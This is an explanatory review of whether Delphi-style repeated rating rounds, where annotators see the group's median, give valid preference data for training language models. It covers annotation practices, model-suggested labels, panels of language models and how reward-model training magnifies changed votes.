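Nobody appears to have published a preference dataset for training language models in which raters saw the group's median and then rated again. AI companies describe their data collection only in outline, so an unpublished one may exist. The closest published practices each use part of the procedure. Some projects show people one another's proposals, while others let the people who label or rate the data discuss their disagreements or see a label suggested by a language model.

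### Judgements collected alone

Annotators who produce preference data usually don't know what the others chose. According to *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), paid annotators typically compare two of a model's answers, and developers resolve disagreement between annotators only implicitly. Suppose six annotators prefer a blunt answer and four prefer a gentle one. A reward model trained on all ten choices learns to score the blunt answer somewhat higher, but the annotators don't find out that they were closely divided.

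Developers can get agreement by hiring annotators who already agree with them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how OpenAI chose annotators for InstructGPT, a language model it trained on human feedback in 2022. Candidates who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time faced a "soft" rejection. Such screening removes dissenters much as dropout does in a Delphi panel, but it happens before the first round, so the finished dataset has no record of them.

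For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI had about 1,000 members of the public from 19 countries rank four possible answers to each of up to 20 requests on which people might reasonably disagree. They also explained their rankings and rated some criteria for a good answer. They worked alone, and there was no second round of ranking after a summary of the first.

OpenAI used the participants' rankings to revise the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave. A language model ranked the same answers according to the document, and participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. OpenAI turned some of the disagreements into proposed changes, reviewed them internally and adopted some. The public's views therefore influenced training only indirectly, through the Model Spec, which OpenAI calls a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance.

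OpenAI acknowledges that it did not check the final proposals with the participants. It could have asked them in a second round whether each proposal matched what they had meant, without showing them a group median.

The criteria from the same study also lacked a second round. In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), each participant rated six ready-made criteria per request from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add her own. Nobody else saw an added criterion, so only the person who wrote it rated it. In a classic Delphi, the whole panel would then rate such suggestions. Without that step, a developer can't tell whether an unusual criterion matters to one person or to many who hadn't thought of it.

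Hitzig and colleagues also released a shorter version with up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per request. A language model helped to merge and select the criteria, and the researchers warn that the result often reflects the dominant views among participants. In a follow-up study, this version ordered pairs of answers the same way as the crowd's average ranking 76% of the time. It was less accurate for individual raters, predicting their choices only a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

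People can also reconsider without a group. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) asked 21 people what counts as respectful behaviour in a simulated orchard and nine people what a self-driving car should do in moral dilemmas. A language model guessed which features mattered to each person, suggested others, and let the person reconsider. Each participant's individual reward model was 9% to 12% more accurate than one built without this reflection. Participants saw nobody else's answers, so they could not conform to a group, although the language model's suggestions may have influenced them.

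### Consensus by calculation

Some methods calculate what they call a group consensus, although no group ever reached one. *FGD-Align*, by Pan, Yu and colleagues, starts from the median of judgements that annotators have already given and repeats a calculation until the result settles. The repetition resembles a Delphi study, but the annotators don't rate anything again.

Their program turns each annotator's comparison of answers A and B into a score, from 0.1 if B is clearly better to 0.9 if A is clearly better, with 0.5 for a tie. It finds the median score and gives annotators less weight the further their scores are from it. It then computes the weighted average and repeats the weighting, measuring distance from that average instead of the median.

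Suppose four annotators give ratings of 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The average is 0.55 and the median is 0.6. After one pass, the annotator at 0.1 has a weight of 0.04, the others have weights between 0.80 and 1, and the consensus rises to 0.68. After a second pass, that annotator's weight is zero and the consensus is 0.69. In a later step, all four count again, with weights that depend on how close each is to this consensus.

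The closer the final figure is to 0 or 1, the more strongly training pushes the model toward one answer. A figure near 0.5 gives both answers about equal weight. This matters for many examples, since annotators had disagreed on 39% of the roughly 10,000 comparisons in one of the datasets.

The calculation reduces the influence of outliers, much as raters shifting toward the median would. However, all four original scores remain available, so a developer who prefers another formula can recalculate from them. This would not be possible if the developer had kept only a panel's second-round ratings.

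### Proposals, votes and drafted statements

In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) called the use of deliberation to align AI "remarkably nascent". The best-known experiment that year was Anthropic's collective constitution, a written list of principles for training a model. About 1,000 Americans suggested principles and voted on them through Polis, an online platform, and Anthropic trained a model on the result. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that this model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's standard principles.

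Participants could see what others had proposed before they voted. A proposal reveals that at least one person holds a view, which puts much less pressure on voters than learning that 80% of the group holds it. Accounts of the project describe proposals and voting, but no second vote after the first was counted. Even so, *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the principles the majority chose would govern the model for everyone, including users who disagreed with them.

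OpenAI funded similar experiments called Democratic Inputs to AI. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, the experiments had problems with biased participant selection, frequent shifts in public opinion, and difficulty combining opinions on polarising issues. A Delphi organiser would call the shifts a lack of stability and want to know whether the same people had changed their minds or different people had answered.

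Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine (2024) comes closer to a Delphi process. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) describes how a language model drafts a statement for a group, participants rate it, the model revises it, and agreement emerges as these steps repeat. Participants therefore see a summary of the group's opinions between ratings, but in words rather than as a number.

Delphi participants re-rate the same item, whereas here the statement itself is revised, so ratings can rise because the wording has improved, without anyone changing their opinion. Opinions also seem to have changed. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that, in evaluations with over 5,700 participants, groups were less polarised afterwards and people often preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. These results do not show whether people accepted arguments or moved toward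 what looked like the group's view.

*The Deliberative Deficit* objects that high ratings show only that a model can find wording that appeals to people who start with different views. People who want to double the arts budget and people who want to halve it might all endorse "The city should fund the arts responsibly". A Delphi median is a number, so it can't hide a disagreement behind a vague phrase, but the item that participants rate can still be vague enough to hide one.

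Wikibench uses deliberation to label data. *CALMA* (2025) describes it as a way for a community to build evaluation datasets through discussion, with room for uncertainty and disagreement as well as consensus. These datasets are used for testing models rather than training them.

| Practice | What people see before judging | Do they judge again? | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual preference data | The answers to compare | No | Trains a reward model |
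| Collective constitution | Other people's proposals | No second vote described | Chosen principles train a model |
| Habermas Machine | A drafted group statement | Yes, after each revision | Ratings train the system that drafts statements |
| OpenAI's collective alignment | The answers and ready-made criteria | No | Indirect, through the Model Spec |
| Blair and colleagues | A language model's suggestions | Yes | Each person gets a reward model |
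| Pan and colleagues | The answers to compare | No | Calculated consensus weights the training |

### Annotators who discuss and adjudicate

Researchers often let text annotators compare their answers. *Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (2026) describes the usual steps. At least two experts label a sample of perhaps 40 to 50 articles without seeing each other's labels, the organiser calculates their agreement, and the experts then discuss their disagreements to find and fix unclear definitions before the main work begins. This is a good reason for discussion, but the discussion makes any later rise in agreement hard to interpret.

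In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), annotators looked for arguments with unstated premises. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.018 on the first set of texts to 0.454 on the third. Between the first and third sets, the researchers told them to write out each premise and conclusion, then narrowed the kind of content that counted. Clearer rules and easier decisions could explain the whole rise.

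Discussion had a smaller measured effect in *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), where five graduate students divided French citizens' contributions into separate arguments. After a third of the work, four of them met to discuss contributions that two people had divided very differently, and the fifth read a report. The average difference between annotators then fell from 0.10 to 0.08, though they might have improved with practice anyway. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), annotators labelled 150 texts both before and after their main work, which makes it possible to measure such changes. The researchers then trained models on each set of labels.

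Adding a new annotator can show how much agreement depends on a shared history. The annotators in *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) settled disagreements through several rounds of discussion, which also led to new guidelines. In the second round, three experienced annotators agreed on whether stigma was present in 62% of items. In the third, which included a new annotator, agreement fell to 39%. The new annotator found stigma in 66.7% of the items, while the two returning annotators found it in 30.0% and 24.7%.

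The newcomer may not have learnt the task properly, or the experienced annotators may have developed a narrow idea of stigma that other readers don't share. The comparison resembles giving a panel's items to a fresh panel, but one newcomer is too few to tell which explanation is right. If several newcomers all found stigma in about two thirds of the items, that would suggest that the experienced annotators were the unusual ones.

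Adjudication can replace annotators' labels without persuading the annotators to change their minds. In *Beyond the Keyword* (2026), two annotators labelled 1,000 Arabic posts about anxiety and disagreed on 489. One researcher then proposed a final label for every post, a second checked it, and the two researchers settled any differences by consensus. For the disputed posts, the final label matched the first annotator's in 164 cases, the second's in 245 and neither's in 80. The researchers also changed 120 of the 511 labels on which the annotators had agreed, so neither annotator had chosen the final label for 200 of the 1,000 posts.

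The researchers may have applied the guidelines better than the annotators did. But they acknowledge that the second reviewer could have anchored on the proposed labels, and that only the first-round figure measures agreement between two independent annotators. A model trained on these labels would be trained mainly on two people's reading of the guidelines.

In *DeliChess* (2026), twelve annotators classified 34 remarks from group discussions of chess puzzles, saw the reference labels, and then revised their answers. Average agreement with the reference rose from 65.4% to 92.3%, which removed 78% of the disagreement. The share of remarks for which all three of a person's labels matched the reference rose from 35.3% to 83.8%. The researchers say that the revised figures measure how people responded to the reference and must not count as independent reliability. The same warning would apply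 to the second round of a Delphi, although organisers rarely give it.

### Labels suggested by a model

A language model can also supply the label that annotators see. In *DyMT-ESB* (2026), people labelled conversations for social bias, then reviewed only the cases where they had disagreed with a language model, with its label and reasoning shown. Agreement with the model could only rise or stay the same, because nobody reconsidered a case where they already agreed. The researchers therefore treat the review as a test of whether people find the model's label acceptable.

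A better experiment compares people who see suggestions with people who do not. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, did this with 410 online workers. In the main part, workers read 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination in New York and chose from 20 labels, such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt. Some saw no suggestions, and others saw GPT-4's labels as plain text, as text that named AI as the source, or already highlighted on the screen. The table shows how many of GPT-4's labels the workers also applied.

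| Annotators who had to apply the label | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four of five | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

The suggestions had a large effect. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI did not remove this effect, and unanimous agreement was highest when the labels were already highlighted. Annotators who saw suggestions worked no faster, but they reported understanding the task better and feeling more confident. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the others, so they were probably still reading.

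Suggestions also changed which motives appeared common in the community. The number of excerpts labelled "basing decisions on data" rose from four without suggestions to 19 with them, which moved it from among the rarest motives for vaccination to a tie for second most common. A health department might plan a different campaign as a result.

Schroeder and colleagues then tested the models against the majority's labels, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong labels and missed ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of unassisted annotators and 0.79 against those of annotators who had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1, an open model, likewise rose from 0.44 to 0.79. The scores rose because each model's suggestions had changed the labels it was tested against, not because the models had improved.

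The suggestions may have made the labels better. Someone choosing from 20 labels will overlook a few, and a suggestion may remind her of one that fits. But a researcher would need reason to think the model's reading was more accurate than people's before calling the higher agreement an improvement, and such reasons are hard to find for interpretive questions. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 are also old by now. Better models may deserve more trust, but people might find their suggestions even harder to resist.

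The experiment measures the combined effect of a suggestion on everyone who sees it, but not how far it moves any one person, because nobody recorded an answer before seeing the label. A Delphi study keeps each participant's first rating, and an organiser who wants to use model suggestions could do the same by collecting an independent label first. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that showing the model's confidence or alternative labels might also reduce the suggestion's effect, much as a histogram gives a Delphi panel more than one number to consider.

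Models have also influenced preference judgements less directly. For *RMB* (2024), a test set for reward models, Claude 3 Opus generated features of a good answer. Annotators read these, picked the five that seemed most important, and then chose between two answers. They agreed 70% of the time on helpfulness and 86% on harmlessness. No group chose without seeing the features, so it is unclear whether the features increased that agreement or steered the choices.

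Some projects have a model make most of the judgements. In *RLTHF* (2025), people labelled only 6% of one preference dataset, and reward models trained partly on GPT-4o's labels extended the human corrections to the rest. Accuracy rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o alone to 89.6%. That so few human labels made this much difference is a reason to collect them before anyone sees the model's answer.

### Panels of language models

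In the New York experiment, GPT-4's labels matched Llama's more closely (0.62) than either model's labels matched those of unassisted people (0.47 and 0.44). Models can therefore agree on an interpretation that most people would not have chosen. This matters because researchers increasingly use panels of models in place of panels of people.

Sometimes the models answer separately. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) uses the majority vote of eleven models to approximate the correct label, and scores each model by how well it matches that vote. On film reviews, the scores ranged from 0.935 to 0.991. High scores show that the models give similar answers, and a mistake they share is treated as the correct label.

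Other researchers let the models influence one another. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) compares single models, averages of independent answers, and a consensus reached after deliberation. Its tests include 44 events for which a prediction market quoted odds, so it has an outside standard for accuracy. More discussion does not always help. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites a benchmark in which complex ways of combining models' answers could do much worse than picking the best of several.

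*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), whose title states its main finding, used panels of three or seven models and recorded their confidence before and after debate. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) removed the arguments. Each model received a list of the opinions that all the others supported and had to reply with only the opinion it supported, so any influence must come from the distribution of opinions.

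Khan and Prithula's *(Ψ) PSI-DELPHI* is the closest match to a Delphi on values. They asked Gemini 3 Pro, ChatGPT 5.2 and DeepSeek v3 to rate, from 5 to 10, how much protection six things deserve in the regulation of education. The models then received one another's anonymous scores and reasons, along with the mean, and rated all six again. All three gave people a 10 in both rounds. The table shows their other scores from each round.

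| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | First mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth and quality of knowledge | 9.5, 9.5 | 9, 9.5 | 9, 9.5 | 9.17 |
| Society | 9, 9 | 8, 8.5 | 8, 8.5 | 8.33 |
| Data | 8, 8 | 7, 8 | 8, 8 | 7.67 |
| Teaching and assessment | 7, 7 | 6, 7 | 7, 7 | 6.67 |
| Institutions | 5.5, 5.5 | 5, 5.5 | 6, 6 | 5.50 |

The average standard deviation over all six items fell from 0.34 to 0.08 in one round. Rater 1 kept all its scores, and all seven changes by the other two models went toward them. Five of these changes matched Rater 1's scores exactly, and six went past the mean, so they were not partial moves toward it. The final consensus is therefore close to Rater 1's first answers.

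The other models may have adopted Rater 1's reasons or simply its scores. One model wrote "I accept the consensus view that this is foundational" when justifying a change, but a model's stated reason is weak evidence of what produced its score. The report is also inconsistent about Rater 2. For example, its chart shows a first score of 9 for knowledge, but the written justification describes a rise from 8. If the justifications are right, Rater 2 moved even further than the chart shows.

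The scores show what three models produce in response to one prompt, and they include no human judgement of the question. Khan and Prithula nevertheless interpret the result as a finding about values, that truth deserves nearly as much protection as people do. Adding a fourth model trained on similar text would provide less independent evidence than adding a fourth person from a different background.

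Telling a model to play different roles may not add enough variety to its judgements. In the experiments in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), switching models changed the labels more than giving the same model a different expert persona. An organiser who asks one model to answer first as a surgeon and then as a patient may therefore get much the same opinion twice.

The same researchers tested whether models could reproduce a human consensus. They took 336 dialogue remarks that two experts had labelled differently before agreeing on a label, and had models simulate the discussion starting from the experts' original labels. The models reached the experts' decision in about half of the cases. If the experts usually settled on one of their two original labels, choosing between those labels at random would have done nearly as well.

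*The Deliberative Deficit* predicts this kind of failure in any simulated democracy. It argues that models lack the differences in perspective that make human deliberation worthwhile, and that their opinions tend to drift back toward a baseline as they talk. That drift is a serious problem for proposals to let models represent citizens in a debate, because it would hurt citizens with unusual views the most.

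Khan and Prithula recommend their panel for early exploration, with human experts checking or adjusting the weights afterwards, especially when the stakes are high. If those experts see the models' weights before giving their own, they will be in the same position as the annotators who saw GPT-4's labels.

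## Is the consensus a valid signal for training AI?

What the developer wants to learn from the ratings determines whether it matters that raters saw each other's. A second-round rating of 7 may reflect what a rater is willing to accept better than what she thinks. A measurement is valid only if it measures what its users think it does, so a developer has to decide what the ratings are for before choosing which round to use.

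### Three roles for annotators

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a system against a reward model. In the extension role, they apply the designers' own standards to cases the designers have no time to judge. In the evidence role, they give the designers independent information about facts or about what a community believes. In the authority role, their judgement counts because of who they are, usually a representative group of the people the system will affect. Coyne does not discuss repeated rounds, but conformity has a different effect in each role.

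| Role | Coyne's example | Effect of conformity |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Should the system sound excited or neutral? | Helps if the group understands the designers better than the rater does |
| Evidence about a fact | Is this medication dose correct? | Makes the agreement look like stronger evidence than it is |
| Evidence about a community | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? | Distorts the split that the developer wants to measure |
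| Authority | Should the system say who won the 2020 US election, or refuse to answer? | Depends on whether the raters accept the procedure |

In the extension role, annotators' independence has little value. The designers can overrule any answer they dislike, and an annotator who has misunderstood their standard can improve by copying colleagues who understand it. But the panel's median is only an estimate of the designers' view. If the designers would rate a blunt answer 4 and the panel's median is 6, feedback will pull an annotator who correctly rated it 4 toward 6. Showing annotators the designers' own scores would work better. OpenAI did something similar for InstructGPT: its researchers answered annotators' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room.

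When judgements are used as evidence, they are useful mostly because they are independent. Suppose eleven annotators judge whether a stated drug dose is correct, each is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Six call it correct and five call it wrong. Five votes on each side cancel out, which leaves the developer with the evidence of one vote for "correct". If the dose was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, it now has a 60% chance of being correct. The annotators then see the split, and the five join the majority without learning anything about the drug. A developer who treats the eleven matching votes as independent will calculate a 99% chance that the dose is correct, when the chance is still 60%.

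Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, suggest that developers might not want to count everyone equally if some evaluators have influenced others. But reducing the weight of the five annotators who changed their votes doesn't solve the problem here, because even if the developer ignores them completely, the remaining six agree unanimously, which suggests a probability of 92%. The developer can get the right answer only from the first-round votes.

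When ratings are used as evidence about a community, the developer wants to know how opinion in it is split. Coyne therefore recommends using a percentage instead of a majority verdict, and advises against treating agreement between annotators as a sign of quality. If 30% of a panel find a lyric offensive at first and only 10% do after feedback, the second figure is a worse estimate of how many listeners will be offended, since listeners won't see the panel's ratings. If raters are instead asked "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?", they are predicting other people's reactions, and the first-round results are good evidence about those reactions. But the developer already has those results and gains little by having the raters repeat them.

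Coyne compares annotators with authority to a small legislature. Legislators often change their votes to reach a compromise, and the resulting law still binds everyone. A compromise among annotators could also be binding if they knew that the last round would decide the matter and accepted this procedure as fair. If they thought they were only giving opinions, the organiser would be treating answers they changed out of politeness as binding decisions. An organiser could ask them whether they accept the procedure before the first round, and again once they know the result.

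Coyne argues that annotators with authority need to be a random or representative sample, and that the developer must agree to follow their decision. Most Delphi panels would not qualify, because organisers usually pick people for their expertise. A developer could also choose the panel, the items and the summary, and then present the result as the public's decision. Coyne warns that this would let a company appear to share responsibility while keeping most of the control.

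He also notes that people find majority rule easier to accept when there are many votes, because those who lose on one issue may win on another. The developer needs the first-round votes to check whether the same people keep losing, because after feedback a permanent minority may appear to agree with the majority on every issue.

### How training magnifies a few changed votes

Suppose six of ten annotators prefer a blunt answer to a gentle one. They see the split, and two of the four in the minority change sides. Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of someone preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards. Fitting it to the votes gives:

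reward gap = ln(share preferring blunt ÷ share preferring gentle)

The gap is ln 1.5, or 0.41, for the first-round split of 60:40, and ln 4, or 1.39, for the second-round split of 80:20.

The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high rewards, but subtracts a penalty for departing from the starting model. The smaller the weight on this penalty, the more the rewards count. If training finds the best possible trade-off, the result is:

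odds of blunt to gentle after training = odds before × e^(reward gap ÷ penalty weight)

Suppose the penalty weight is 0.5 and the starting model is equally likely to produce either answer. After training on the first-round votes, the model favours the blunt answer 2.25 to 1, compared with 16 to 1 after training on the second-round votes. Changing two votes out of ten therefore raises the blunt answer's share from 69% to 94%.

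A penalty weight of 0.5 is mild. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives an equivalent formula and reports that developers typically use weights between 0.01 and 0.1. The table shows the odds in favour of the majority's answer at three weights.

| Split among annotators | Reward gap | Weight of 1 | Weight of 0.5 | Weight of 0.1 |
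|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51:49 | 0.04 | 1.04 to 1 | 1.08 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 60:40 | 0.41 | 1.5 to 1 | 2.25 to 1 | 58 to 1 |
| 80:20 | 1.39 | 4 to 1 | 16 to 1 | Over 1 million to 1 |

With a penalty weight of 1, the model's answers match the annotators' split. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out that with no penalty, even a 51:49 split would lead the model to give only the majority's answer.

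These figures assume that the reward model learns the split exactly and that training reaches the optimum. In practice, reward models generalise from other comparisons and make mistakes, and developers often stop training earlier. The result also depends on the starting model. If it gives the gentle answer nine times as often as the blunt one, then with a weight of 0.5 the first-round votes leave the gentle answer ahead by 4 to 1, while the second-round votes put the blunt answer ahead by 1.8 to 1. The formula shows how training can magnify a changed vote, but it doesn't predict what a particular system will do.

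Conformity can reverse an annotator's preference between two answers even if she only scores each answer separately. Suppose she gives the blunt answer a 5 and the gentle answer a 6, and then sees that the group medians are 8 and 5. If she moves more than a quarter of the way to each median, her scores change order, and a developer who converts scores into comparisons will record the opposite preference. The typical pull of 0.34 that researchers measured in a counting game would be enough to cause this. Annotators with weak preferences switch first, so disagreement disappears from the comparisons sooner than from the scores. Conformity is less of a problem for a developer who trains on average scores, because a pull toward the median usually moves the mean only a little.

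### The case for later rounds

First answers are often poor evidence of what people want. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers should check whether annotations are preferences at all before working out how to combine them. Some are non-attitudes, answers people give to complete the task although they have no opinion. Others are preferences people construct on the spot from whatever comes to mind. In Converse's study of public opinion, people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave almost unrelated answers.

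Ghafouri and colleagues also examined two collections of feedback on AI systems. Inconsistent ratings leaned in particular directions, so the errors did not cancel out. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The results therefore depend heavily on people who may not have had a settled view, though this doesn't prove that the remaining annotators were right. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that annotators did not notice when researchers swapped their preferences.

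A defender of the Delphi method can therefore say that the first round is no purer than the second, and that the second at least gives people a chance to think. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) supports part of this argument. It claims that people develop their values by putting them into words, so an annotation tool should help them identify and reconsider the reasons behind a choice.

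People can reconsider their ratings without seeing the group's median, and showing it may even hide the fact that some of them have no opinion. Someone with no opinion about an item has little reason to resist the median, and if she copies it in both the second and third rounds, her ratings will look perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating questions to detect such non-attitudes. In a Delphi, the organiser would have to repeat them before showing any feedback, or after a delay long enough for people to forget it.

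Feedback is better at catching mistakes than a second look without it. A rater who has read the scale backwards, for example, will probably notice that her 2 is surrounded by 8s, which she might not discover by rereading the item alone. But if most of the panel have misread the item, the median will draw the careful readers toward the error.

Feedback can also hide a badly worded item. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each may answer consistently, so repeating the question would not expose the misunderstanding. If showing them the group median then brings their scores together, they appear to agree although they are still answering different questions. Defining "helpful" would be more useful than another round.

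Careless rating is a weaker reason for group feedback than it seems, because training already favours the majority, which removes some random error. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed 37% of the time in the preference dataset they used, and that researchers attribute much of this disagreement to random error. If feedback has already moved annotators toward the majority, training magnifies their agreement a second time.

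The last argument for later rounds is that a single system has to serve people who disagree. A rater who prefers gentle answers may be willing to accept blunt ones, and her final rating may reflect that. This is the best argument for using final-round ratings in the authority role, and it resembles the earlier defence of averaging among friends who want to agree on a restaurant. But a developer can ask about acceptance separately, with one question about how good an answer is and another about whether the rater could accept a system that gives it.

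People also don't all have to share one AI system. Conitzer and colleagues compare using several systems to a group splitting up for dinner because a minority would hate the majority's restaurant. They acknowledge that separate systems could divide people unnecessarily and might conflict with each other, and that some institutions, such as a national government, may need one system for everyone.

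### The case against later rounds

People who disagree with a group sometimes know something that the others don't. Coyne cites standpoint epistemology, the view that people in a particular social position may notice harms that outsiders miss. He calls a training process self-defeating if the developer recruits annotators for their different experiences of harm and then averages those differences away. A developer who shows a diverse panel its median rating and invites everyone to reconsider risks a similar mistake earlier, while still collecting ratings.

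Losing these ratings also weakens methods that protect minorities. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) derives ways to train a system for the greatest total benefit while limiting the harm to any person or group. For example, suppose eight people rate a blunt answer one point above a gentle one, and two people rate it three points below. The average favours the blunt answer by 0.2 points, but a rule that nobody may lose more than two points would reject it.

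After feedback, the two dissenters move halfway toward the typical difference, so they now rate the blunt answer only one point below the gentle one. The rule accepts it, although the answer may do them as much harm as before. (Such a rule also assumes that a point means the same to everyone, which is doubtful with or without feedback.)

A developer may have good reasons to discount some views, since minorities are sometimes wrong and no system can please everybody. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proves that under its approach a developer can leave out extreme outliers and still reproduce the population's divisions fairly closely. But a developer who starts from first-round ratings can decide openly whose views to discount and explain why, whereas in second-round ratings some views have already faded without anyone making that decision.

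The organiser's choice of summary is a second problem, because what people see beforehand can affect their preferences. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), a paper on AI training, reports that a single video of an AI agent's behaviour significantly shifted people's preferences between its actions. It distinguishes calibration from manipulation by whether the demonstration is representative of what the agent really does.

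This test is sensible for a video but too weak for a Delphi. The mean and the median are both honest summaries, yet in an earlier example the same panel accepted an item after seeing one and rejected it after seeing the other. If the organiser chooses the summary in advance, she cannot pick it to get the result she prefers, though her choice may still happen to favour one side.

The organiser might answer that every questionnaire influences people and that there are principled reasons to choose the median. Conitzer and colleagues describe an evaluator who thinks a response deserves a 3 but expects two others to give it a 6. Honest scores produce a mean of 5, but she can lower it to 4, closer to her own view, by reporting 0. The median is 6 whether she reports 3 or 0, so she gains nothing by exaggerating. This is an advantage because it removes a reason to score dishonestly, but the median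 may still strongly influence raters to conform.

The third problem is false certainty, which training can magnify, as shown above. A developer could make training gentler by increasing the penalty weight. With a weight of 1 and an unbiased starting model, the trained system would reproduce the split in the ratings, but this would be the second round's 80:20 split, not the original 60:40.

The developer also can't easily undo the conformity afterwards. In the earlier panel of ten, everyone moved halfway to a median of 7, so the developer might try doubling each rater's distance from 7. The three low raters, whom the questionnaire recorded as 5, would return to 3, close to their original ratings of 2, 3 and 3. But the rater who had moved from 6 to 7 would stay at 7, so the item would still pass with 70% support, when it would have failed with 60% on the original ratings. Real raters are also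 pulled toward the median by different amounts, which nobody knows exactly. Conitzer and colleagues worry more generally that correcting for psychological effects could remove valuable information, or give someone an excuse to remove inconvenient feedback.

### Remedies and their costs

The developer can avoid some of these problems by collecting or using the ratings differently. None of the remedies is free of drawbacks.

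| Remedy | What it achieves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Train on first-round ratings | Keeps judgements independent of the group's | Also keeps misreadings and hasty answers |
| Keep every round | Lets the developer compare rounds and change the method later | The developer still has to choose what to train on |
| Train on the whole distribution | Keeps the size of the minority | Needs many annotators for each item |
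| Show reasons without numbers | Gives people something to think about other than the group's score | Takes time to read and edit |
| Confirm with a fresh panel | Tests whether the result depends on having seen the group's ratings | Needs many new raters |

Keeping the ratings from every round is the easiest option, because the organiser has already collected them and storing them costs almost nothing. The developer can then train one reward model on the first round and another on the last, and count the prompts for which the two models score different answers highest. If there are few, the choice of round hardly matters for that dataset. If there are many, people can examine the written reasons for those prompts instead of trusting either round.

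First-round ratings are the natural choice for measuring what a community thinks. For factual questions, a developer might prefer a second rating that each annotator gives after rereading the item without group feedback. This would correct some careless answers while keeping the ratings independent, but everyone would have to do extra work, including the majority who made no mistake.

Reasons can help people reconsider, and the earlier panel trial suggests that people converge less when they see reasons alone than when they also see the group's ratings. The organiser has to merge comments that make the same point, so that the number of comments doesn't reveal the majority's view. Merging gives her some influence over which arguments seem important, which she could reduce by letting the commenters check the merged versions.

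*Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* asked five computer science graduate students to examine the considerations behind an alignment judgement, using requests from the CoVal dataset. They were selected because they were likely to have views on alignment already. Such a small group can show that the task is workable, but not how much reflection would change the public's answers.

A developer can test how much seeing the ratings contributed to the agreement by showing a fresh panel the original panel's reasons but none of its ratings. This comparison needs large panels, so testing every item would be expensive. A developer might instead test a random sample of items, plus any on which a mistake would do serious harm.

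### Keeping disagreement in training

Independent ratings are of limited use if the developer records only the majority's choice, because a 60:40 split is then treated the same as a 95:5 split. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for training on the full distribution of annotators' answers when annotators disagree systematically, so that the model learns how much people disagree as well as which answer most of them chose.

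Training on proportions requires a good estimate of the distribution. If 60% of a population prefer the blunt answer, there is about a one in three chance that at least four of five randomly chosen annotators will prefer it, so the split can look like 80:20 or more without any conformity. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) found no advantage in training on proportions when there were few annotations per example. Training on single labels did slightly better in all 12 comparisons, but no difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. When the full distributions were available, the two approaches performed equally well.

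How a developer combines comparisons also affects which answer wins. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) apply social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine preferences. They explain that a Bradley–Terry reward model behaves much like the Borda rule, which scores an answer by how often people prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative. If the developer first replaces the votes on each pair of answers with the majority's choice, the result resembles the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests an answer wins.

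Suppose six people rank three answers A, B, C, and four rank them B, C, A. A majority prefer A to each of the others, so A wins under Copeland. Under Borda, A scores 60%, because 60% of people prefer it to B and 60% prefer it to C. B scores 70%, because 40% prefer it to A and everyone prefers it to C. B wins as a compromise that nobody ranks last. But if just one of the four people adopts the majority's ranking after feedback, A's score rises to 70% and B's falls to 65%. Conformity has then removed the compromise that the reward model would have found by itself. (This assumes that people compare every pair equally often and that the reward model can fit any set of scores.)

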